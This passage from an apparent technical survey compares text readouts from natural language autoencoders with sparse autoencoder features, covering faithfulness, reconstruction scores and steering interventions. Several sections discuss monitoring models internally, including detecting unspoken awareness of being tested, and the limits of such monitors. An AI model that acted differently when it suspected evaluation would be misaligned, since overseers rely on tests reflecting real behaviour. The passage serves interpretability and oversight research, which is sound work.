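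A missing feature can't make a claim more credible. Suppose a dictionary has a poison feature that is active for 80% of activations with poison and 5% of those without. It is inactive for the other 20% and 95%, so its absence multiplies the odds of poison by 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. A claim about poison that had a 64% chance of being true, the average for themes in the Opus 4.6 texts, would then have a 27% chance.

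For an idea that the dictionary doesn't cover, such as the Oxford paper, a missing feature multiplies the odds by 1, so the claim is as likely to be true as it was before anyone looked at the features, about 24% for an average detail.

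## What faithful can mean, and which sense each readout reaches

The figures of 64% for themes and 24% for details measure how often claims are true of the text the model was processing. A claim can be true of the text and still explain nothing about the model. Researchers use "faithful" for at least five properties of an explanation, and the tests for one property often don't apply to the others.

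### Five senses of the word

The invented chat about the dog and the grapes can illustrate all five, at the line break just before the answer:

| Sense | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text |
| Truth about the input | The claims are true of the chat |
| Decodability | Someone with only the activation could recover the claimed information |
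| Use | The information affects what the model does |
| Process | The text correctly describes what the model is computing or what it believes |

A text about a small terrier that ate something toxic may be sufficient for a good reconstruction even though the chat has no terrier in it.

"The user's message is eight words long" is true of the chat, but nobody could decode this from the activation if the activation contains no word count.

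A simple classifier may well be able to decode from the model's activations that the user's message ends with a question mark. But if removing the question mark wouldn't change the model's answer, the model isn't using that information to choose its answer.

The model probably uses the grapes, since its answer would change if the dog had eaten a carrot. A text might describe the model as working out how grapes damage the kidneys, but this could be a false account of the process, because the model may simply have memorized that dogs, grapes and vets go together.

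The senses of "faithful" don't strictly build on one another. In the case of the supposed Russian speaker, the claim was false about the user but helped explain Claude's reply.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a reconstruction score measures only sufficiency. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

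1. The score rewards a text for bringing the reconstruction close to the original activation, and for nothing else.
2. For this, the text only has to identify the activation, which means picking it out from other activations.
3. A text can identify an activation and still misdescribe what it does.
4. So a good score doesn't establish that the description is true.

Šekrst and Geld give the example of a readout with two claims. The first is that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. In the extreme case, the first claim gives the reconstructor everything it needs. Deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would then leave the score unchanged. In practice, any change in wording moves the reconstruction a little. Šekrst and Geld point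 out that the score then depends on where the words move the vector, whether or not the words are true.

A true text can identify something without explaining it. If a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first phrase indicates how the model gets from the question to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would score the two phrases equally. By contrast, when earlier researchers replaced a Texas feature with a California one, Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Sacramento", which is evidence about what the model's internal state does.

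People can also give convincing accounts of decisions they never made. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the faces afterwards. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers knew these reasons were wrong because they had their own record of the choice, whereas a reconstruction score provides no such record of what an activation does.

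### Whether a good score is at least evidence

The best reply is that if true descriptions usually score better than false ones, a high score should make people more confident that a text is true, even though it doesn't prove it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence for this. In their deletion test, removing true claims affected the reconstruction more than removing false ones. They also changed "reward" to "penalty" in readouts about the formula that rewards even numbers, and the reconstruction changed enough to alter Claude's answers. Words about the meaning of a situation can therefore affect the reconstruction.

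Šekrst and Geld answer both points. The edited word moved the reconstruction to a different region, but a false word pointing to the same region would have scored just as well. In the deletions, false claims related to the input mattered more than unrelated ones. They argue that a score measuring truth would treat all false claims alike. The ordering makes more sense if the score measures closeness to the right subject.

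The answer about deletions overlooks that a related false claim usually contains something true. "The dog is a terrier" may get the breed wrong but still correctly implies that there is a dog, while "the cat is a Siamese" gets even the animal wrong. Deleting the terrier claim can therefore remove some true information, so it might affect the reconstruction more than deleting the Siamese claim even if the reconstructor responded only to truth. This means the deletion test can't show whether the reconstructor also responds to something other than truth.

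The reply works for claims about the general subject of the input, where a good score does seem to be some evidence of truth. It doesn't yet work for claims about what the model is doing, because all the deleted claims were about the input. The flat rate of false claims during training also counts against the reply, since a reward that strongly favoured truth should have lowered that rate. A better test replaces a claim with a false one that is equally specific and about the same subject.

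### Which activation, and which account of it

Denamganaï ran such a test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, after explaining why an NLA might be expected to do badly on it. The formal part of the paper treats training and oversight as two different games between a speaker, who sends a text, and a listener, who must act on it.

In training, the speaker is the verbalizer and the listener is the reconstructor. They try to minimize

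$$J = \text{average of } \bigl(1 - \cos(h, \hat{h})\bigr)$$

where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The formula contains no other activation and no competing description, so the text never has to rule anything out.

In oversight, the listener is a person who has the text and several accounts of the activation, one true and K false. The person has to rank the true account above the false ones:

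$$\text{success} = \frac{\text{number of false accounts ranked below the true one}}{K}$$

Random guessing scores 1/2 on average. Denamganaï calls the task *identification* if the competing accounts describe other activations, and *discrimination* if they are false accounts of the same activation. For the dog chat, identification might mean telling its text apart from one about trademark law, and discrimination might mean telling "the dog ate grapes" from "the dog ate onions". Denamganaï conjectures, without proof, that training can produce perfect identification while leaving discrimination close to chance.

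The experiments used the reconstructor in place of a person and ranked the accounts by how close each one's reconstruction came to the real activation. This should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and because a person would never have the real activation for comparison.

In the earlier results, identification was perfect but discrimination reached only 60.2%. Given texts altered to include a false claim, the reconstructor still matched them to the right activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original texts. This is good evidence for a version of the premise that a text can identify an activation while misdescribing it, though the false claims were about the input rather than what the activation does.

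The 60.2% may still reflect a weak preference for truth. When Denamganaï replaced one word mechanically, without trying to create a false claim, the original text won 48.0% to 50.9% of the time, depending on the method. Fluent false claims were predicted to be harder to reject than these crude replacements, but they were easier to reject. The direct comparisons had p-values between 0.048 and 0.096, so this isn't strong evidence.

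Geometry helps to explain why a changed claim has so little effect. A typical reconstruction is about 22 degrees away from the real activation, and changing one token moves it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating the angles as distances on a flat surface, which is accurate enough here, the new error is

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

The error grows by only about 0.06 degrees, which matches the average increase Denamganaï measured for a false claim. The reconstruction changes with the claim, but a score based on its distance from the activation hardly changes.

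### A model whose contents are known

Nobody has a complete list of what a real activation contains, so Dingeto used a *sandbox* of small models trained on synthetic stories, the setting in which the private codes appeared. Each story fills five blanks in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The activation is taken after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it can't contain the last two, and the verbalizer can only guess them.

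Dingeto judges faithfulness one claim at a time. A claim c has to be true and also *grounded*, which means that the reconstruction gets noticeably worse when someone changes only that claim. In symbols:

$$\Delta r(c) = r(\text{text}) - r(\text{text with } c \text{ changed})$$

Here r is the similarity between reconstruction and activation, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched pairs and 1 is a perfect match. In the example below, a claim counts as grounded if Δr is above 0.05.

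After ordinary training, an NLA described Mia as being at the market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell. The reconstruction score was 0.94, but the individual claims did badly:

| Claim | True? | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Market | No | 0.10 |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 |
| Painting | No | 0.14 |
| Shell | No | 0.00 |

The text is almost entirely false but sufficient for a very good reconstruction. The reconstruction barely depends on the only true claim. The largest drop in reconstruction quality comes from the painting, an activity the activation can't contain, and the word "painting" is apparently one of the private codes.

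Information was also lost between the activation and the text. In a second set of stories, about a marketplace, simple classifiers recovered some details from the activations 55% to 72% of the time, but the texts stated those details correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

### Training the model to keep information readable

Dingeto first tried two obvious remedies. Training a model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions erased information from the activations. Rewarding a verbalizer for grounded claims mostly taught it to restructure its sentences.

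A third approach, called RECAP, worked better because it trains the model under study to keep chosen information easy to decode. During language training, Dingeto adds small linear classifiers that must predict this information from an activation in a middle layer. The model and the classifiers minimize a joint loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{language-modelling loss} + w \cdot \text{classifier loss}$$

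For the stories, the classifiers predict details such as the place and the object. A larger w gives their errors more weight. To check the result, Dingeto trained new classifiers afterwards, since the original ones and the model might have adapted to each other.

In the sandbox, these fresh classifiers recovered the chosen details every time in all five runs. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 0.1%. New NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen details correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. For Mia's story, the text now had the right name, place and object, and changing any one of them lowered the score by 0.32 or 0.33.

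The new text also correctly mentioned juggling, but changing that claim had no effect on the score. The activation can't contain the activity, so the claim was a lucky guess among eight possibilities, true of the input but not decodable.

The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 words and measured how well newly trained classifiers could tell whether each had occurred recently. Their AUC, the chance of ranking a passage with the word above one without it, was 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model without the special training. The verbalizer's claims about these words were correct 44% to 46% of the time, up from about 6%. At the same coverage, a classifier's claims were correct about 80% of the time, so the text was less reliable than a classifier even when the information was readily available.

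RECAP also has practical limits. It doesn't work on a model whose weights are already fixed, and it protects only information chosen in advance. When training continued without the classifiers, the AUC for one group of words fell from 0.983 to 0.827 within 250 steps.

Dingeto warns that the model may not use the information it stores. Replacing the activation changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003. This isn't very surprising, because the classifier loss rewards the model for keeping a word readable even if the word doesn't help with anything else.

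### What adding a sparse autoencoder changes

Like Dingeto's classifiers, an SAE's encoder reads an activation with simple arithmetic, so it can provide evidence that the text lacks. If the verbalizer mentions poison, the idea may come from the activation or from the verbalizer itself. But if a feature is active almost only when poison is relevant, it works as a decoder for poison, and its activity is evidence that the activation contains this information.

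The words "almost only" matter a lot. In an invented example, poison is relevant at 100 of 10,000 tokens, and a poison feature is active at 80% of those and 2% of the rest. The feature is then active at 80 tokens where poison is relevant and 198 where it isn't, so poison is relevant at only 29% of the tokens where the feature is active. On a test with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant tokens, the same feature would classify 89% of tokens correctly. If the feature were active at 0.1% of irrelevant tokens instead of 2%, the 29% in the original example would rise to 89%.

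*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and grades the evidence for such claims. The evidence for a label is weak if it comes only from selected passages where the feature is active. It is moderate if the label predicts the feature's activity on new passages, both where the feature is active and where it is inactive. It is strong if the label also survives difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

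With a label of that quality, the two readouts reach different senses:

| Sense | Text readout | Feature with a well-tested label |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The reconstruction score measures it | Only the whole list can be sufficient |
| Truth about the input | Fairly good for themes, poor for details | Good if the model has understood the input |
| Decodability | A hypothesis | Supported |
| Use | A hypothesis | Not shown |
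| Process | A hypothesis | Not shown |

The entry for decodability assumes that a linear tool has less room to invent things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that SAEs and linear probes "presumably have less capacity to hallucinate" than a verbalizer. They also think a verbalizer has less room to invent than a model answering a follow-up question about the whole transcript, because the verbalizer gets only one activation.

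This seems right about the arithmetic. An SAE encoder can't write a new sentence about terriers, and anyone can recompute its scores. Dingeto's comparison on Pythia also favours the linear reader, although the linear classifiers in that comparison learned from correct answers and an SAE doesn't.

However, nonlinear classifiers aren't the only ones that can infer kidney damage from a dog and some grapes. A linear reader can do it too. Take an activation with one number for "dog" and one for "grapes", each either 0 or 1. A classifier could report kidney damage whenever

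$$0.6 \times \text{dog} + 0.6 \times \text{grapes} > 1$$

The classifier doesn't predict kidney damage for a dog alone, at 0.6, but does for a dog with grapes, at 1.2. If kidney damage usually follows in the training texts, the classifier will be accurate, even though the activation contains only the dog and the grapes. An SAE feature for the same combination could easily get a label about kidney damage, because the passages the label is based on would mention kidneys. The label would then add kidney damage that the feature itself doesn't represent.

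A linear readout has less capacity to add content that the activation does not contain, but it can add some. A matching feature still makes it more likely that a claim is decodable, if someone has tested the feature's label on cases such as a dog with harmless food, grapes without a dog, and kidney damage with neither. An inactive feature is weaker evidence that the claim is not decodable, because a narrower feature may cover the concept instead, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn.

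### Why neither readout alone reaches use or belief

Whether the model uses some information depends on what later layers do with it. The SAE and the verbalizer both describe only the activation, so even a perfect list of its contents would be the same if no later layer used that information.

Denamganaï puts this more generally. An activation settles a claim only if the claim is true in every run that could have produced exactly that activation. Nothing computed from the activation can settle more than the activation itself does. If a model could reach the same vector by reasoning about kidneys or by recalling a memorized fact, the features would be identical in both cases and the verbalizer would produce each text with the same probability, so combining the readouts would not reveal which route the model had taken.

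Evidence that the model uses a piece of information has to come from changing the model's state and measuring the effect. This evidence can still be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

Faithfulness to the model's beliefs is harder still to establish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 readouts from each of many transcripts and flagged a transcript if any readout indicated that Claude knew it was in a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 real evaluations, including 7 in which Claude never voiced suspicion. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic reduced the rate or left it unchanged. The researchers conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of being tested, but they don't treat the rates as estimates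 of how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

Šekrst and Geld's objection about benchmark formatting applies here. It gets some support from one of the excerpts counted as awareness, "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known set of programming problems. Recognizing a format is different from believing that one is being tested, just as a student can recognize an exam question in a textbook.

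A matching feature about benchmarks wouldn't establish that the model believes it is being tested, but a comparison that separates the question's format from the actual situation might help. One could put a benchmark-style question into a believable homework chat, and hide a test in an ordinary-looking request with suspiciously convenient details. If the text and the feature both indicate a test in the homework chat but not in the hidden test, they are poor evidence of belief. The opposite result would make belief more plausible, although both might still be responding to the suspicious details.

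Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and marking the role claims as hypotheses until someone tests them on the model. They also suggest assuming that uncheckable claims are wrong at least as often as checkable ones. In the dog example, "a pet has eaten something poisonous" would be reported as identifying the activation, and an active poison feature can support it. "The model is deciding to recommend a vet" is a claim about the activation's role, so it would stay a hypothesis until tested, even if a feature for veterinary care were active.

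## Testing a dual readout by intervening on the model

If a model bases its answer on something that both readouts report, changing that part of the activation should change the answer in a predictable way. In the invented chat about the dog and the grapes, toxicity appears in both readouts just before the answer. Removing it from the activation should make the model less likely to send the owner to a vet. Changing something irrelevant, such as the dog's breed, should make no difference.

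A reconstruction score can't replace intervening on the model, because one false claim in a text barely changes the score, even though the model's answer may depend entirely on that claim.

The irrelevant change is necessary because any large change can disrupt a model. A common control is a random vector of the same length, as in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how a model represents the language it is writing in. With 2,048 numbers per activation, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any chosen one, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. If the random vector changes the output as much as the chosen one, the effect comes from the size of the change. This is a fairly weak control, though, because later layers may ignore most directions. A vector of the same length with a different meaning is a stricter control.

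### Steering with an edited text

An NLA lets researchers design the change in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit a text readout, run the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, and add the difference to the activation:

$$\Delta = \hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}} \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The subtraction cancels any error that the two reconstructions share. The strength α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation, so at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation.

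They tried this on the couplet about the carrot, where the text at the line break mentions a rabbit as the probable end of the rhyme. In that text, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and they added the resulting vector at the line break only. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

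A stricter test, *direct patching*, replaces the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, scaled to the original activation's length. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. The NLA for Opus may therefore have been at the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

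Measurements on another model make the last explanation plausible. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the typical reconstruction error was about 38% of the activation's length, while changing one token of the text moved the reconstruction by about 3%. Direct patching inserts the whole error along with the much smaller edit. Steering leaves out the error but enlarges the edit. At a strength of 0.5, it would make a 3% change about 18 times as large. The rabbit edit changed many words, so it was presumably larger before scaling. Still, successful steering doesn't show that the edit would have had an effect without being enlarged.

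Another weakness of the rabbit experiment is that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might have made that word more likely anywhere. The experiment with the formula that rewards even numbers avoids this problem. Claude always gives the odd number the user asks for when the formula is absent from its system prompt, but almost always gives an even number when it is present. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text for the bracket that closes the formula's tag, averaged the vectors from five such texts and added the average at that token. They did this ten times with new texts. Claude gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

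This is better evidence, because the edit replaced only the words about the reward. But Claude also gives odd numbers when there is no formula. The vector may have turned the reward into a penalty, or it may just have weakened the information about the reward, and either would lead to more odd numbers. Asking for any whole number could distinguish the two explanations. Odd answers should then rise well above their usual share if the vector created a penalty on even numbers, but only return to that share if it weakened the information.

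The result is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the formula can switch Claude between even and odd answers, and so can small changes to the prompt or even to the numerical details of the computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

### What a working edit proves

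Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a better-controlled test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The behaviour under study was doubt, which Vitenko counted whenever the first sentence of a new paragraph contained a marker such as "Wait" or "Hmm". The last paragraph of the text readout at a paragraph break predicts what comes next. Vitenko replaced it with a prediction of either doubt or continued work, and added the resulting vector once, at a strength of 0.25. The table shows how often the model's next paragraph started with doubt:

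| Vector | Where the model had originally continued | Where it had originally written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had a clear effect in the predicted direction where there was room for one, and the random vector had little effect. Low strength was essential because at larger strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. Someone who tested only strong edits could have mistaken general disruption for a meaningful effect.

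However, experiments like these test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. The difference between "mouse" and "rabbit" points from rabbits to mice even if the verbalizer made the rabbit up. Vitenko's main experiment, for example, averaged the edits from 35 paragraph breaks in a single solution into one fixed vector and added it at paragraph breaks in different problems, without any new text readouts. On 1,319 school maths problems, the vector shortened the model's output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points.

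The vector worked well, although the readouts behind it probably weren't very good. The NLA's FVE was only 0.304 on reasoning, compared with 0.632 on web text and chats, and one of its texts quoted a sentence that isn't in the solution. Vitenko acknowledges not having tested whether generic hand-written texts would have worked as well.

For a dual readout, the most important comparison is between the verbalizer's text and a hand-written one. If a hand-written text about rabbits and mice gives the same vector as the verbalizer's text, steering with that vector shows that the model responds to this direction, but it isn't evidence that the verbalizer read the activation correctly.

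### Removing or amplifying a feature

On the feature side, the change needs no text. One can remove a feature by subtracting its direction w, multiplied by its strength x, or amplify it by adding more of the direction:

$$\text{remove: } h' = h - x\,w \qquad\qquad \text{amplify: } h' = h + \alpha\,w$$

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do research with sparse autoencoders, describes the version that amplifies the feature. Both versions leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE can't reconstruct. Comparing the model's output before and after the intervention shows whether the feature's direction has an effect.

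Removing a feature doesn't always remove the information it represents. Suppose "poison" points along (1, 0) with a strength of 10, and "food hazards" points along (0.8, 0.6) with a strength of 5. The activation is then (14, 3). Subtracting "poison" leaves (4, 3), which still has 4 units in the poison direction. *Steering the Language Axis* uses a more thorough method that sets the activation's whole component along a direction to that component's average. If the average is zero, this leaves (0, 3), but it also removes most of "food hazards".

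In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested removal on the simplest features, those that respond to a single word and its variants. They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's *logit* for that word, a score that the model converts into a probability. As a control, they removed other features of similar strength. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than the control did in 178 of 208 layers.

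The effects were often small. In Gemma-2-2B with Google's SAEs, the word's logit dropped by an average of 0.02 for features in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 for those in the last quarter. If the other logits stay the same, these drops multiply the odds of the word by 0.98 and 0.77. Across all the models, only 13% of the features for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of those for numbers. The test also covers a narrow kind of use, because these features are mostly active on the word itself, where the logit measures the model's tendency to repeat the word.

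Removing a feature from an early layer mostly disturbed the layers after it, while removing one from a late layer changed the output more directly. An early feature may therefore be useful even if removing it has little effect on the output.

The effect of removing a feature also depends on the choice of SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, removal had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with Google's SAEs and in 18 of 25 with another set. In two Llama-based models, Cho and colleagues found that removing a feature left the word at roughly its old rank in a prediction taken from the same layer for 96% to 98% of the features, apparently because other features made up for the loss. If removing "poisoning and toxic substances" has no effect on the advice about the dog, the model may still be using that information through other features.

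A feature can also predict behaviour very well without causing it. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The feature most strongly linked to failure had a label about cryptographic keys. It was active almost only when the object was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that object.

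Removing the feature didn't help, and the model got 2 of the 45 sentences right instead of 3. This is evidence against the explanation that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new sentences with different random seeds, "the keys" remained difficult, but this feature had the strongest link to failure in only one of five runs. A text readout that mentioned keys would have matched the feature without explaining the failure.

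### Replacing the activation with its features

One can also replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue. If the model's predictions get much worse, the feature list lacks something the model uses.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, build a certificate on this idea. They use the version of the model with SAE reconstructions to calculate an upper limit on the original model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, in bits per token:

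$$\text{original loss} \le \text{SAE loss} + \text{gap} + \Delta \times \text{missing rate}$$

The gap is the average difference in loss between the original model and the version with reconstructions. The missing rate is how often a new text needs a feature that was absent from an earlier sample. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits here. The full formula adds a margin for the limited number of test texts. The certificate is informative if the limit is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

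| Llama-3-8B, in bits | Layer 16 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE loss | 10.722 | 6.206 |
| Gap | 5.448 | 0.915 |
| Δ × missing rate | 0.879 | 0.049 |
| Limit, without the margin | 17.049 | 7.170 |

Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 fail no matter how many texts one tests. Layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 pass, though layer 20 needs about 450,000 test texts and layer 30 only about 10,000. Later layers do better partly because they amplify reconstruction errors less. The layer made much less difference in GPT-2 small, so this pattern doesn't hold for every model.

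The test is easy to pass. Layer 30 passes even though using reconstructions there changes the model's most likely next token about a third of the time. The test may also partly explain the poor results for early layers, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep a fixed number of the strongest features regardless of an SAE's own sparsity rule. They also stress that the certificate covers only how well the model predicts text, not what individual features mean or cause.

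An SAE can do well on average and still damage a particular ability. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs to minimize the usual error and also preserve what linear classifiers can recover from activations. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the distortion in such classifiers' predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% without making reconstruction worse. The model's predictions for ordinary text were also at least as close to the original. But in all three pairs of training runs, accuracy on sentences like the one about John and Mary was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower than with ordinary SAEs.

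This is possible because a new classifier can adapt to the reconstructions, whereas the model's later layers can't. Suppose a model stores "dog" as (1, 0) and "poison" as (0, 1), and the reconstruction swaps them. A classifier trained on the reconstructions will tell the two apart perfectly, but the later layers will process "dog" as "poison". Deshpande keeps the usual reconstruction error in the training objective to prevent changes like this, but smaller ones can remain. The experiment covered one layer of a small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other layers or models. It does show that a readout can preserve more of the information in an activation and still disturb what the model does with it.

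### A rigged calculator and an unexpected language

In the rigged calculator example, the text readouts suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand and gone back to it instead of using the tool's 492. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this explanation with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. The estimates use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the model. Besides the "ends with 91" features, the graph contained an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. Claude attended to both results when it wrote its answer, but more strongly to the number it had calculated itself.

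This goes further than comparing labels with a text, because it links the features to the answer. It also refines the original explanation, since the tool's result did reach the final step but was outweighed there. But gradients only estimate the effect of small changes. A more direct test would be to remove the "ends with 91" features and check whether Claude then reports 492.

The researchers tested the replies in Russian by changing the prompt rather than the activations. They replaced "vodka", the one obvious cue, with "champagne", and Claude still answered in Russian. They then counted mentions of each language in the text readouts for five transcripts, in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The readouts mentioned the right language well before Claude used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

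This pattern led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained half-translated examples before they found any. Finding them is strong support because the prediction was specific and concerned data that nobody had examined for this purpose. Proving that these examples caused the switching would require training a model without them.

### What three manipulations show about evaluation awareness

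The claim that Claude suspects it is being tested is harder to check, because there is no record of what Claude believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make this suspicion more or less likely, then measured whether the text readouts changed accordingly. A grading model judged whether each readout expressed awareness of being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 readouts by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

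The rate of awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The rate on ordinary coding transcripts was 4% (2 of 50). With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary use.

The researchers also steered Claude directly. They took the difference between its activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and those for a matched control prompt, and added or subtracted this vector at every layer. On all six evaluations they sampled, the readouts showed awareness of being tested more often when the vector was added and less often when it was subtracted, even on two sets of exam questions where Claude never mentioned a test.

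Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just taken a measurement in the lab and wanted help with the result. The rate did not rise in any of the eleven, though several of the drops were within the noise.

These results show that the readouts track something related to being tested, but not that Claude believes it is being tested. A readout that reflected only the format of a test would also differ between evaluations and real conversations, and would also change after realistic rewriting. The steering vector comes from a prompt about testing, so adding it may put the topic of testing into the activations without making Claude believe it is being tested.

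The rates also depend on the number of readouts, since one aware readout among the 50 is enough to flag a transcript. Suppose each readout has a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such mistake in 50 readouts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. With 500 readouts from the same model, it would be 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

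To show that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers would have to change the suspicion and measure a change in something other than what the model says about tests. For instance, a vector that reduces the suspicion might make harmful actions more common, while a vector of the same length with a different meaning doesn't. Even this would show only that the model uses a representation of testing, not that it believes it is being tested.

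### A joint test on one token

Nobody seems to have used both readouts to plan interventions on the same activation. The following test is a proposal, and its example is invented. It uses the line break before the answer about the grapes, where the text mentions something toxic and the feature "poisoning and toxic substances" has a strength of 29:

1. Write down the prediction before changing anything. According to both readouts, the activation contains something about poison. If the model uses this, removing it should make the model recommend a vet less often.
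2. Sample 200 answers from the unchanged model and count how many recommend a vet.
3. Delete every mention of poison, danger and kidney damage from the text readout, and turn the edit into a vector with the reconstructor, averaging over five texts.
4. Remove the poison feature by subtracting 29 times its direction.
5. As a control, change "terrier" to "poodle" in the text and turn this edit into a vector too.
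6. Give all three vectors a length of 29, apply each one separately at the line break, and sample 200 answers each time.

If the four features in the example are perpendicular and make up the whole activation, the activation has a length of about 81. Adding a vector of length 29 then corresponds to a strength of α = 0.36, which is within the range used in the published experiments. With 200 answers per condition, a difference of more than ten percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

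| Text edit | Feature removal | Control | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer vets | Fewer vets | No change | The model uses information about poison at this token |
| Fewer vets | No change | No change | Other features carry the information, or the text edit changed more than poison |
| No change | Fewer vets | No change | The feature matters, but the reconstructor doesn't translate the words into its direction |
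| No change | No change | No change | No evidence that the model uses the information here |
| Any result | Any result | Fewer vets | The push is too large, so repeat the test with shorter vectors |

If both interventions work, it's worth calculating the cosine between their vectors. A cosine near 1 means they are practically the same intervention, so the second success adds little. If the cosine is low, the two results are more independent, but the vectors may also be affecting the answer in different ways. Reading the answers can help show whether they changed as predicted. The change fits the prediction if the model stops recommending a vet because it now treats the grapes as harmless, but not if it stops because it has started writing about recipes.

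The text edit can reduce mentions of vets even if the verbalizer only guessed that the activation contained poison, because the edit's vector points away from poison either way. Running the same edit on a chat in which the dog ate a carrot would show how much of the effect depends on what the activation contains. Feature removal is less prone to this problem because it subtracts only as much of the direction as the SAE detected.

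If neither intervention makes the model recommend a vet less often, the model may still be using the information about poison. Later tokens can attend directly to "grapes" in the user's message, so intervening only at the line break may not block the information about what the dog ate. One could repeat both interventions at every token from "grapes" onwards. If the model still recommends a vet just as often, then most likely either the information about poison reaches the answer in a form that neither intervention removes, or the model would recommend a vet for any sick dog.
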